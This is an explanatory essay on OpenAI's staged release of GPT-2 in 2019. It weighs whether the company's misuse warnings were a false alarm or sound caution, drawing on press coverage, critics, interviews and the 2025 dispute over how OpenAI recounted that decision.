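# GPT-2's staged release and the overestimate of its potential for misuse

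## What GPT-2 was, how it was released and what OpenAI warned of

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that can write text because it is trained to predict the next word. OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, spam and online abuse. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. When it released the full model on 5 November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

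People have argued about the episode ever since. Some see it as a false alarm (a warning of serious harm that does not follow when the system is released) and a reason to discount what AI developers say about later systems. Others see the delay as sensible caution about something nobody yet understood. Still others think OpenAI named the right abuses but expected them far too early. Which view is right depends largely on what happened after the release, but also on what OpenAI predicted in February 2019, which was less than most people remember.

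### How a language model works

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "the ship went down in the" it might give "storm" 20 percent, "harbor" 10 percent and "teapot" almost zero. To write, a computer picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to pick the next one. For its samples, OpenAI limited each pick to the most probable words.

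Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text $x$ as a product:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the text's tokens (words or fragments of words) in order, and each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can take in 1,024 at a time. Nothing in the formula is specific to news stories, product reviews or translation. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn these anyway, because the web contains many examples of them.

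A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts to make the words that actually came next in the training text more probable. The number of parameters is a rough measure of the model's size. The weights are the file of learned parameters, and the dispute over GPT-2 is about who should have had that file and when. Anyone who has the file can alter the model or run it on their own machines for any purpose, and the developer cannot monitor them or take the file back.

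The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of texts to change what the model writes. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of Amazon reviews, after which its staff could generate a review by specifying a star rating and product category.

### What GPT-2 could do

The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, which it collected by following links on the discussion site Reddit with a score of at least three from users' votes. None of the links dated from after December 2017, so anyone who wanted the model to write fake news about 2019 would have had to supply the recent events, either by fine-tuning the model or by putting them in the prompt, the opening text that the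 model continues.

GPT-2 did very well on tests of prediction, beating the previous record on seven of eight datasets without having been trained on any of them. In one test, LAMBADA, a program must supply the last word of a passage, which people can do only if they have read much of the text before it. GPT-2 got 63 percent right, compared with 59 percent for the previous best and more than 95 percent for humans. Its results were weaker on more practical tasks, such as summarizing and answering questions, and OpenAI called them "far from state-of-the-art".

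The quality of GPT-2's prose caused the alarm. In its announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI judged that the model's samples felt close to human quality and stayed coherent over a page or more. It also acknowledged repetition, abrupt changes of topic, and mistakes about how the world works, such as fires burning under water. Getting a good sample took a few tries. About half of the samples were reasonable on subjects that the training pages covered heavily, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. OpenAI had picked the published samples by hand, though it believed them to be "not too unrepresentative".

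The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reprinted a GPT-2 sample that reads like a wire report but gets facts wrong. A person wrote two sentences about the theft of a train carriage of nuclear material in Cincinnati, and GPT-2 continued with the name of the rail line, a federal investigation and a grave statement from Tom Hicks, the Energy Secretary. A hurried reader might well accept the passage, but there has never been an Energy Secretary of that name. The passage also puts Research Triangle Park, which is in North Carolina, at the University of Cincinnati.

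If half of a model's synthetic text (text written by the model) comes out wrong, its usefulness depends on the job. Someone who wants three fake articles a day can generate six and discard the worse ones. But producing ten thousand social media posts a day means either paying people to read them, which uses up much of the saving, or accepting thousands of bad posts.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that early tests of GPT-2 had shown it was possible to produce "malicious-esque content quite easily". TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) repeated the remark. On the day of the announcement, Miles Brundage, a researcher on Clark's team, said in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* that he was impressed that the model wrote coherently and that it could do so "at a superhuman rate and scale".

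### The release, February to November 2019

In February OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of the model, code for generating text with it, and the technical paper. It withheld the training code, the training data and the weights of the three larger versions. It released the larger versions later.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Size as first stated | Share of full model | LAMBADA accuracy | Published alongside |
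|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | 8% | 46% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | 23% | 55% | Sample outputs of all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | 50% | 60% | Report on the release, template agreement for sharing models with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (1,558 million) | 1,542 million | 100% | 63% | Stronger detector, updated report |

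The two columns of sizes differ because OpenAI miscounted. It explains in the notes to its code repository, *gpt-2*, that its original parameter counts "were wrong due to an error". The technical paper and the posts of February and May therefore give 117, 345 and 762 million parameters for the models that later documents list at 124, 355 and 774 million.

The LAMBADA accuracy figures from Radford and colleagues give a rough idea of what OpenAI was holding back at each stage. The second model scored more than nine points higher than the smallest. The full model was twice the size of the third and scored about three points higher. LAMBADA tests prediction, not persuasion, so these figures don't show how much more dangerous the full model was, but they suggest that OpenAI had already released most of the ability by late August.

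OpenAI calls this procedure a staged release, which means publishing a family of models from smallest to largest, with time between steps to study the effects. (The term is narrower than iterative deployment, the later idea of releasing systems early and often so that developers and society learn from their use.) OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the procedure as if it had been the plan from the start. The February announcement contains no such plan. In it, OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months, and the term "staged release" first appears in its May update. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) likewise says OpenAI revised its stance in May. So a reader in February had no particular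 reason to expect that OpenAI would ever release the full model.

In February, OpenAI used the phrase "responsible disclosure". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) explains that the term comes from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program tell the maker first and the public later. The comparison is loose, because a software maker can fix the flaw before the public learns of it, but no single company could fix the public's readiness to believe what it reads.

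From May on, OpenAI also shared the larger models privately. Four research groups, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, worked with it on questions such as whether readers would believe the text and whether extremists could use it. OpenAI explained its reasoning at each step. In May it said it had considered, among other things, how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human help this took, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, and what signs of misuse there were. In August it said that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. By November other groups had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its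 own schedule, partly to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

### What the February announcement predicted

The warning takes up a few paragraphs under the heading "Policy implications". OpenAI began with the benefits it could "anticipate", writing that systems like GPT-2 might lead to writing assistants, better dialogue programs, translation and speech recognition. It used a weaker verb for the harms, writing "We can also imagine the application of these models for malicious purposes". It named four such purposes: generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating the production of abusive or faked social media posts, and automating the production of spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It added that there might be others it could not yet foresee.

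OpenAI was firmer about the general trend. It concluded from GPT-2 and earlier work on fake images, audio and video that technology was making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper. It pointed out that political actors were already using fake accounts and organized teams to harass people and drown them out. Researchers would class many such efforts as influence operations, which are covert, organized attempts to sway public opinion, often with false accounts or false stories. OpenAI also wrote that the public "will need to become more skeptical of text they find online". It did not hedge this prediction with "can imagine", but the prediction was about the whole class of technology and had no date.

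OpenAI held back the model because it worried that people would use "large language models" to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text "at scale". The warning was about large language models in general, and it gave no indication of quantity more specific than "at scale". OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It hoped the case would start a discussion about when AI researchers should publish, as biotechnology and computer security researchers had been discussing for years in their own fields.

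OpenAI also conceded that the delay could not contain the technology, since some researchers were able to train an equivalent model from the published description and release it themselves. Some soon did. OpenAI expected the delay only to limit how many organizations could publish such a model at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

The announcement lacks several things one would want from a forecast. It gives no date by which any of the four abuses should appear and no probability for any of them. OpenAI did not estimate how many fake articles or spam messages to expect, or how much worse they would be than what people were already writing by hand. The only deadline, six months, is for the next public discussion of the strategy.

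This vagueness seems to have been honest. Solaiman and colleagues write that OpenAI was "unsure about how to best characterize such risks" at the time. About a year later, in Weights & Biases' *Miles Brundage — Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage recalled that OpenAI hedged its claims because its staff disagreed. Some worried most about causing harm, and others about letting outside researchers check the work. He also recalled that the worry was set off by in-house trials such as the generator of Amazon reviews, which "seemed pretty scary".

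### "Too dangerous to release"

Most people know the episode by the phrase "too dangerous to release", which is not in the announcement. Its earliest traceable use is in the headline of Alex Hern's Guardian article *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release* (2019), published on 14 February, the day of the announcement. The full headline still had "may be" before the phrase and "say creators" after it.

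Some headlines soon dropped the "may be". On 15 February the Independent ran Harry Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), which stated the danger as definite but still attributed the claim to OpenAI. Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be “too dangerous to release”* (2019), published the same day, kept the "may be" but put the words after it in quotation marks, as if someone had said them. TechCrunch followed on 17 February with *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It's Considered too Dangerous to Release*, a headline that Charles W. Bailey, Jr. passed on to readers of the site Digital Scholarship. A host of the podcast Practical AI remembered the phrase as Wired's. By April 2026 it had become a plain statement by the company in the title of surprisetalk's post on the forum Hacker News, *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous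 to release* (2026), which a commenter there counted among "classic OpenAI moments".

OpenAI had contributed to the story itself, though, by briefing selected reporters by email before the announcement, on condition that they all wait until the same hour to publish. According to The Next Web, about half of that email concerned GPT-2 and the other half the ethics of releasing such models, which made the two easy to confuse. Some reporters also got to try the system. BetaNews' *Fake news* describes how the Guardian fed it the opening line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and got a plausible continuation. OpenAI knew that it was leading with the risk. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Clark compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the grass, and said that most manufacturers "would not lead their press strategy with: we've made a slightly leaky mower". He explained that OpenAI did so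 because journalists thought the risks of AI were undercovered, and a story about them might lead to a better discussion.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI later said it had never meant to suggest that it knew GPT-2 was dangerous. It said it was just not sure the model was safe, and was more concerned about text generators in general. Clark had said something similar to the press at the time: "We need to perform experimentation to find out what they can and can't do." This fits the text of the announcement. Still, OpenAI had published a paper but withheld the model, citing "malicious applications of the technology", so it was unsurprising that newspapers concluded it thought the model dangerous. The headlines overstated OpenAI's confidence and made a provisional decision sound final, but they were right that it was worried about misuse.

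### Why the wording matters when the forecast is scored

The headline claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release is easy to score as a forecast. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, so either GPT-2 had never been too dangerous to release or the world had changed a great deal between February and November. The announcement's wording, "we can also imagine", can hardly fail as a forecast, because a single spammer using a language model in any year would make it true. Anyone who wants to show that OpenAI raised a false alarm will therefore be drawn to the headline, and anyone who wants to show that it was right all along will prefer the announcement.

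OpenAI's announcement gave no probabilities, so a forecaster who saw a 90 percent chance that GPT-2 would set off a large wave of fake text within a year could have signed it, and so could one who saw a 5 percent chance. Stated probabilities would have made the difference between them clear and allowed their forecasts to be scored. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no such wave came, the first forecaster would score 0.81, which is very poor, and the second would score 0.0025.

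The decision to withhold narrows things down a little, since actions carry information too. Holding a model back makes sense if the probability of serious harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, is greater than the cost of waiting. If OpenAI thought that the harm would be a hundred times as bad as a few months' delay, any probability above 1 percent would do. So it could withhold GPT-2 and still think that the model would most likely turn out harmless. (OpenAI published no such calculation, and there is no sign that it made one.)

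A fair test therefore needs a claim weaker than the headline but stronger than the hedge. Roughly, the claim is that releasing the full GPT-2 in February 2019 would have carried a substantial risk that people would soon use it for one or more of the four abuses, and do more damage than they could have done without it. This added harm matters a lot because spam, fake reviews and troll farms were all thriving before GPT-2 existed. OpenAI never put the claim in this form, but without something like it, the delay is hard to justify as protection against misuse, whatever its value as an experiment in publishing.

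The November version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues also offers evidence of what OpenAI had privately expected. It sorts potential abusers into three tiers by skill and resources, and concludes that threats from the lower tiers "are not as immediate as we previously thought". This suggests that OpenAI had expected trouble sooner, and it amounts to an admission that the company had overestimated the danger. The admission is limited to the timing of threats from amateurs and moderately skilled programmers. Solaiman and colleagues drew no such conclusion about states and sophisticated criminal groups, whose work is much harder to observe.

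## The view that the alarm was false and should lower trust in developers

Most of the critics' objections date from the two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, when nobody could yet know whether people would misuse it, so they rely on reasons to expect little harm. OpenAI staff debated some of these critics in TWIML's live panel, *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019).

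Critics argued that OpenAI had hardly tested the danger it warned of, that the announcement worked as advertising, that withholding the model stopped other scientists from checking it, and that lies were already easy to write. People often treated these arguments as one, but each would prove something different.

### Little evidence of danger

Delip Rao, who had worked on projects to detect fake news, believed GPT-2 had been called "too dangerous" with little thought or experiment. Vincent (2019) reported in The Verge that Rao did not think OpenAI had "spent enough time proving it was actually dangerous".

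Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, went through the evidence OpenAI did publish. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter from the week after the announcement, Zhang pointed out that OpenAI had chosen a forgiving prompt as well as a good output. Its showpiece was a news story about unicorns that speak perfect English, and nonsense is hard to notice in a story that starts there. Even so, GPT-2 named the animals after their "distinctive horn" and then gave them four, and it dated a brand-new discovery to two centuries ago. Zhang concluded that a malicious user could not have put any of the samples to direct use. (Zhang had at first linked to the wrong set of unselected samples. After Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed this out, Zhang added a correction saying that they were much closer in quality to the selected ones, which weakens the charge of cherry-picking.)

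The best support for this complaint came later, from inside OpenAI. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Shevlane interviewed a senior member of the lab, given the pseudonym Cameron. Around the turn of the year, Cameron had used GPT-2 in an airport to generate fake stories about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and had posted them to colleagues, noting how many tries each had taken. The samples "got people to freak out a lot more". This was a fair test of whether the text looked good, but it could not show whether readers would believe it or whether it would save a propagandist any money. In April 2019, two months after the announcement, a colleague alarmed Cameron by saying that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions about release.

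So the complaint seems largely right. OpenAI did not know that GPT-2 was dangerous, as it had more or less said itself, but that does not show GPT-2 was safe. Miles Brundage told Vincent that the lab had consulted outside experts and that releasing the full model would be "irreversible". Jack Clark asked on Twitter, in a post that The Next Web reprinted, how anyone should assess the risk of a system whose abilities only testing can reveal, and who should do it. The question is fair, since anyone who wants tests before a warning should presumably want them before a release too. But it is a better defense of delaying the release to run tests than of warning newspapers about fake news before those tests were done.

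Some critics doubted that there was anything new to test. Shevlane quotes a researcher's sarcastic tweet, which noted that GPT-2 had improved on the previous best score on WikiText-103, a test built from Wikipedia articles, by 0.8 and added, "So it's dangerous now." The score is perplexity, which in its simplest form is $p(x)^{-1/n}$ for a text $x$ of $n$ words, where $p(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the text. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. GPT-2 had lowered it from 18.3 to 17.5.

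Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered this point in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang's letter. The previous record holder on WikiText-103 had been trained specifically on that collection, and GPT-2 had not (though its training data overlapped with a few percent of the test). On LAMBADA, the last-word test, perplexity had fallen from 99 to 8.6, where people score 1 or 2. Zelikman was right that this was a real advance, but neither benchmark measures harm.

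### The announcement as publicity

In a blog post that Zeus News carries in full, Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, mocked OpenAI's "puffy press release" and its animation of dancing text. Because the big newspaper stories had appeared at the same time as OpenAI's own post, Lipton inferred that OpenAI had probably orchestrated them. He also saw a habit, noting that OpenAI had earlier won coverage in the New York Times for the unsurprising finding that a program trained toward the wrong goal learns to do the wrong thing.

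People were most annoyed that OpenAI had given journalists early access. Matt Gardner, a researcher in the same field, complained in a tweet reprinted by The Next Web that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he added. Rao told Vincent that the press had been "primed with the narrative OpenAI set them". According to one headline, OpenAI had built an AI so powerful that it "must be kept locked up for the good of humanity".

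If all this is true, OpenAI gained attention and standing from its warning. That doesn't show whether the staff believed the warning or whether it was correct, since a truly dangerous model would have attracted at least as much attention. Shevlane explains that the suspicion was almost impossible to avoid because a powerful new ability is often enough both to earn a lab scientific credit and to create a risk, so a lab that calls its model risky also seems to be calling it a breakthrough. University researchers, who already resented industry labs for being better at marketing their papers, would have been just as suspicious of a true warning.

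Brundage answered that OpenAI had told journalists the model sometimes breaks, and had hoped they would notice this when they tried it. They did notice, "but perhaps not to the same extent we imagined". He conceded that OpenAI should have distinguished more precisely between what GPT-2 could do and the risks of the broader class of systems.

Others thought the coverage was deserved. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI company fast.ai, had been warning about the misuse of language models, but few people listened until OpenAI showed them what such a model could write. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) argued that academics were judging the news by its technical novelty, which was slight, while every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. A reader of Lipton's blog who had followed machine learning since the 1980s wrote that he'd had no idea programs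 could produce such long, coherent passages. Lipton agreed that the public should hear about the state of the art, but objected to their hearing about it from a splashy press release mixed up with "a poorly-articulated policy agenda".

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the "too dangerous" headline "overwrought", but she also called GPT-2's text "astoundingly humanlike". Both judgments are reasonable, because GPT-2 was much more newsworthy as a demonstration of what a program could write than as a danger.

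### Closing the model to other scientists

Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, told Vincent that the decision had put academics "at a big disadvantage". Few universities could afford to train such a model themselves, and AI researchers normally publish their code and models so that others can build on them. According to Zhang, no AI lab had previously refused to publish them on safety grounds.

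Zhang also worried that if other labs began to announce results and withhold the models on safety grounds, some would exaggerate or lie, and nobody outside could tell. Zhang thought nobody would question OpenAI's GPT-2 result, because OpenAI had earned a good reputation through its earlier open work.

If this argument is sound, withholding damages science, and outsiders should treat OpenAI's account of the full model as unverified. The argument has little bearing on whether the model was dangerous. It also doesn't quite justify publishing the model for everyone, because a handful of independent researchers with access could have checked OpenAI's claims. OpenAI could have arranged that before 14 February. Instead, it showed outsiders drafts of the announcement. Sam Bowman, a New York University professor and one of those OpenAI thanks for comments, later said in Axios' *Keeping AI away from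 the bad guys* (2019) that the decision felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed researchers down without any real long-term gain in safety.

The security version of the argument is that openness lets other people find faults and build defenses. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that large language models were the best available tools for identifying the text they generated, so withholding GPT-2 held back countermeasures more than it held back copying. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* argues that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. That seems plausible if a society takes longer to get used to fake text than a company takes to fix a program.

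Zelikman wanted OpenAI to share the model privately with nonprofit institutions, under contract and for specific research. In October, Lawfare praised OpenAI for sharing with trusted partners, since closed publication without such sharing favors large institutions over small ones. But Shevlane reports that researchers at the University of Washington, who were applying for access, realized they couldn't do their work on OpenAI's terms and built their own model instead.

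Zhang argued for openness but would have accepted a short delay for an especially dangerous model, so the disagreement with OpenAI was narrower than the letter's title suggests. Zhang asked OpenAI to commit to a release date, which it had not done in February.

### Lies were already cheap

The argument about added harm is the most relevant to whether the alarm was false. Rao pointed out that writing quality rarely limits fake news, because its makers often just copy and paste from existing articles, which takes no "fancy machine learning", he told Vincent. Similarly, spam filters look at things like the sender's internet address and recent activity, so better prose alone would not get a spammer past them. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can potentially generate fake news too, and asked whether we should stop making babies.

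The point depends on what share of a propagandist's costs goes to writing. As a hypothetical example, if writing takes 5 percent and the rest goes to accounts, evading filters and getting people to look, a model that writes for free cuts the total by only 5 percent. If writing takes 60 percent, the same model lets the propagandist do two and a half times as much for the same money. Rao in effect assumed the share was low, but neither he nor OpenAI gave an estimate.

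Zhang added a comparison with Photoshop, arguing that knowing about photo editing protects people from doctored photos, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs to great effect because few viewers knew that this was possible. Photoshop had done society little damage in thirty years because everyone knows about it. Zhang expected people to become more skeptical of text in the same way. This argument is in tension with the complaint about publicity, because OpenAI's alarming headlines were raising the public awareness that Zhang considered a defense.

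Zelikman's reply was about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. When the US communications regulator moved to repeal its net neutrality rules (which stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic over other traffic), many fake comments backed the repeal, but their nearly identical format showed they were fake. Writing varied comments by hand avoids this problem but takes time and money. GPT-2 could produce any number of short, varied comments on either side of any question. This is a good reply to Rao, because copying and pasting can't produce variety. It doesn't support the warning about news articles, though, since Zelikman admitted that fake news had never needed to be consistent or convincing.

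Anandkumar reached the same conclusion for a different reason. She accepted that automated spam and misinformation were "a real threat" but doubted that limiting access to one model would help, because a government running a propaganda campaign could build its own. Howard estimated that this would take ten rented servers with eight graphics processors each, which would cost about $50,000 for a month, and perhaps twice that with some trial and error. A foreign power could easily pay $100,000 to influence an election, while many of the small organizations that might want to study or resist such a campaign could not. Lipton expected an equivalent model from any of dozens of labs within a month or two, and asked what OpenAI achieved by withholding its own.

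A commenter on Lipton's blog replied that OpenAI had expected others to copy its work and was only trying to buy time for a discussion. Lipton answered that addressing an objection is not the same as answering it convincingly. Howard valued those months more because they would give people some time to prepare, though he thought the people affected would have fewer defenses and less understanding. Howard wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model, but a few days later he told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing and communicated it "sub-optimally".

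If the added harm was small, the alarm was false in the sense that matters, regardless of what OpenAI had tested or believed. But whether the added harm was small depends on how propagandists and spammers work. In February 2019 the critics had no more experiments to support their view than OpenAI had to support its warning, though Rao had experience detecting fake news.

### Bad judgment without bad faith

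Some critics accused OpenAI of not believing its own warning or of inflating it to get attention. Anandkumar's first response on Twitter was "Malicious BS", and researchers told Axios that the whole thing was a media stunt. Others accused it only of bad judgment. Zhang thanked OpenAI for raising the question of misuse but thought it had drawn the wrong conclusion. Lipton saw some truth in both charges. He found it plausible that the staff were genuinely concerned when they saw the fake articles, but he also thought OpenAI had often played up the safety side of immature work.

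Shevlane's interviews are evidence against a simple charge of bad faith. Cameron remembered people saying "don't release this before the midterms", the US elections of November 2018, months before any press campaign. But withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing", a way to start changing how researchers publish before it became urgent. Then in January 2019 Google researchers mentioned in a blog post that their own model might one day generate realistic, long articles. Cameron and others at OpenAI saw that the subject was about to come up anyway, and thought, "We should try and frame this." These recollections come from people with a reputation to protect, but the remark about framing doesn't flatter OpenAI, which makes the rest of the account easier to believe.

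The charge of bad judgment survives even if every word of that account is true. Imagine a lab whose staff are entirely sincere. They see startling samples, they remember the disinformation around the 2016 election, and they don't stop to ask how much a propagandist would gain over copying and pasting. They will raise an alarm, and it may well be false, without anyone having lied. Anyone who wants to show that the alarm was false therefore has no need to prove a publicity stunt, which would be much harder. And OpenAI can't save the alarm by proving that it was sincere. (In 2025 OpenAI itself gave GPT-2 as an example of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, which is an admission about judgment.)

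### Why the critics discount a developer's alarm

The critics' broader conclusion is that a developer gains from seeming powerful, so its alarm is weak evidence of danger. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the developer would warn about a dangerous model than about a harmless one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and the developer would warn about a dangerous model 90 percent of the time. If it would warn about a harmless one only 10 percent of the time, its warning should raise that person's estimate to 50 percent. If it would warn about a harmless one 60 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. The result is the same whether the extra warnings come from a wish for headlines or from staff who frighten easily, so this conclusion doesn't depend on bad faith either.

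People were still using GPT-2 to make this argument in 2026, and some took it too far by treating a developer's warning as a reason to think a system is safe. A warning from a developer with a poor record is still a weak reason to think a system is dangerous. It might, for example, raise someone's estimate of the probability of danger from 10 to 14 percent.

The argument also overlooks the damage a warning does to the developer's own standing. In February 2019 OpenAI impressed the public but angered many of the researchers whose respect a laboratory needs. They were soon joking that they too had made an amazing breakthrough that was too dangerous to share. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI had expected this to be "awful". The more a warning damages a developer's standing, the less tempting it is to give one just for show, though a developer that has misjudged the danger may be willing to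 accept the damage.

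## The view that the delay was sound caution under uncertainty

Defenders of the delay judge it by what people knew in February 2019, when OpenAI had to choose and nobody had studied what people would do with such a model. By that standard, the delay may have been sound even if the critics are right that GPT-2 was harmless. The defenders add that the delay was short, and that OpenAI could end it at any time but could not recall the weights after publishing them. Each partial release also gave OpenAI some evidence before it decided on the next.

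### Judging the choice apart from its outcome

A family that insures its house against fire hasn't wasted its money if the house never burns down. Suppose OpenAI had put the chance of serious harm at 2 percent, and that this was enough to justify waiting. In 98 of every 100 such cases no serious harm would come, and the wait would look foolish afterwards. So the calm that followed the full release is only weak evidence that the delay was a mistake. (It is better evidence that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI feared, which matters for how far to trust the next warning.)

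This defense is weaker because OpenAI could easily have reduced its uncertainty. Its staff had been trying out GPT-2 since 2018, long enough to ask some ordinary readers whether they believed its stories. Failing to do so counts against the announcement more than the delay. In February 2019, the digital rights group EFF wrote that the release strategy "could have been much better", whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up.

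### What OpenAI could and could not undo

OpenAI could withhold GPT-2's weights and publish them later if the model proved harmless, losing only some months. But once it had published them, it could do almost nothing if the model proved dangerous. This is a reason for a developer to wait whenever it is likely to learn something by waiting, even if it expects the model to be harmless.

Howard compared an unannounced release to a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a computer security flaw before defenders have had time to prepare. He wasn't sure he wanted AI researchers to treat such surprises as normal.

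The argument is weaker for GPT-2 than it seems, because OpenAI had already shown that a large enough model could write coherent prose and had published the method, and it couldn't undo either. Howard himself observed that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved at all, and after 14 February every capable lab knew that this one could be.

The later stages were irreversible too. If spammers had started using the 355-million-parameter version in May, OpenAI could have limited the harm by withholding the next version, but it could not have taken back the one already released.

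A developer can correct more of its mistakes if it keeps the weights on its own servers and gives people remote access, because it can then cut off a user or shut the model down. OpenAI released GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, this way. In April 2025 its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced plans for an open language model, which he called "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Caution may not be the reason for the long gap, because a company can also charge for access to a model it keeps private.

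What OpenAI learned at each stage affected its thinking. In May it judged that the 355-million-parameter version carried more risk than the smallest one but substantially less than the full model. In August, *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that research on how readers respond to synthetic text had made OpenAI "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November, by contrast, *GPT-2 1.5B release* described a survey that found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public, which made OpenAI "more inclined to release". If the staged process had been only a formality, OpenAI would have had little reason to report findings that weighed against its own plans.

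There is less evidence that any of these findings changed a release date. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee Shevlane interviewed, admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the final decision, and OpenAI could have learned of those models without a staged release.

### The dispute of March 2025

Six years later, OpenAI disowned some of this caution. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles published in March 2025, it wrote that it had changed its mind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI systems would leap from toy problems to changing the world. It now expected the first AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems.

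OpenAI argued that if AGI comes in one leap, a lab can only practice for it, by "treating the systems of today with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It wrote that it had taken this approach with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, OpenAI argued, a lab learns how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one. OpenAI gave this as its reason for adopting iterative deployment, and wrote that in this case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

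Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and had since left OpenAI, objected on X, as Nolan reported in Fortune. Brundage wrote that no part of the GPT-2 decision had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He said the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time for its caution.

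Brundage worried more about the future than about the history. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". Without such evidence, a company would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI, and said that if he still worked at OpenAI he would be asking what it hoped to achieve by "pooh-poohing caution in such a lopsided way". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

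The evidence from 2019 supports Brundage on the leap. The February announcement doesn't mention AGI, and the four abuses it lists are all things people would do with a text generator. Shevlane traces the worry to a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, whose lead author was Brundage. That report had already discussed whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing for security reasons. It dealt with harm that people do on purpose, which is a different subject from an AI escaping its makers' control.

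OpenAI was right that the staged release of GPT-2 was partly practice. Cameron told Shevlane that if researchers didn't begin to change their publishing habits "when it will seem like a big joke", they would not be ready in five years. Cameron was arguing for deliberately using more caution than GPT-2 itself required, on the assumption that progress would steadily accelerate. In 2025, OpenAI mistakenly tied this kind of practice to the expectation of a sudden leap. A lab that expects gradual progress also has reason to practice while the stakes are low, and it will have more chances to do so.

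Brundage's complaint about the burden of proof fits the passage on GPT-2 better than the rest of OpenAI's statement, which sets out much the same precautions as in 2019. There, OpenAI wrote that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize" and that it might limit some future systems to trusted users. It also called for special care over published weights, because a malicious user could alter the model by fine-tuning it.

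But others shared Brundage's suspicion. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be preparing "potential future justifications" for departing from its earlier safety standards. He also said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, which OpenAI might not be able to do. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, worried that gradual releases could expose the public to harmful abilities before anyone had dealt with them.

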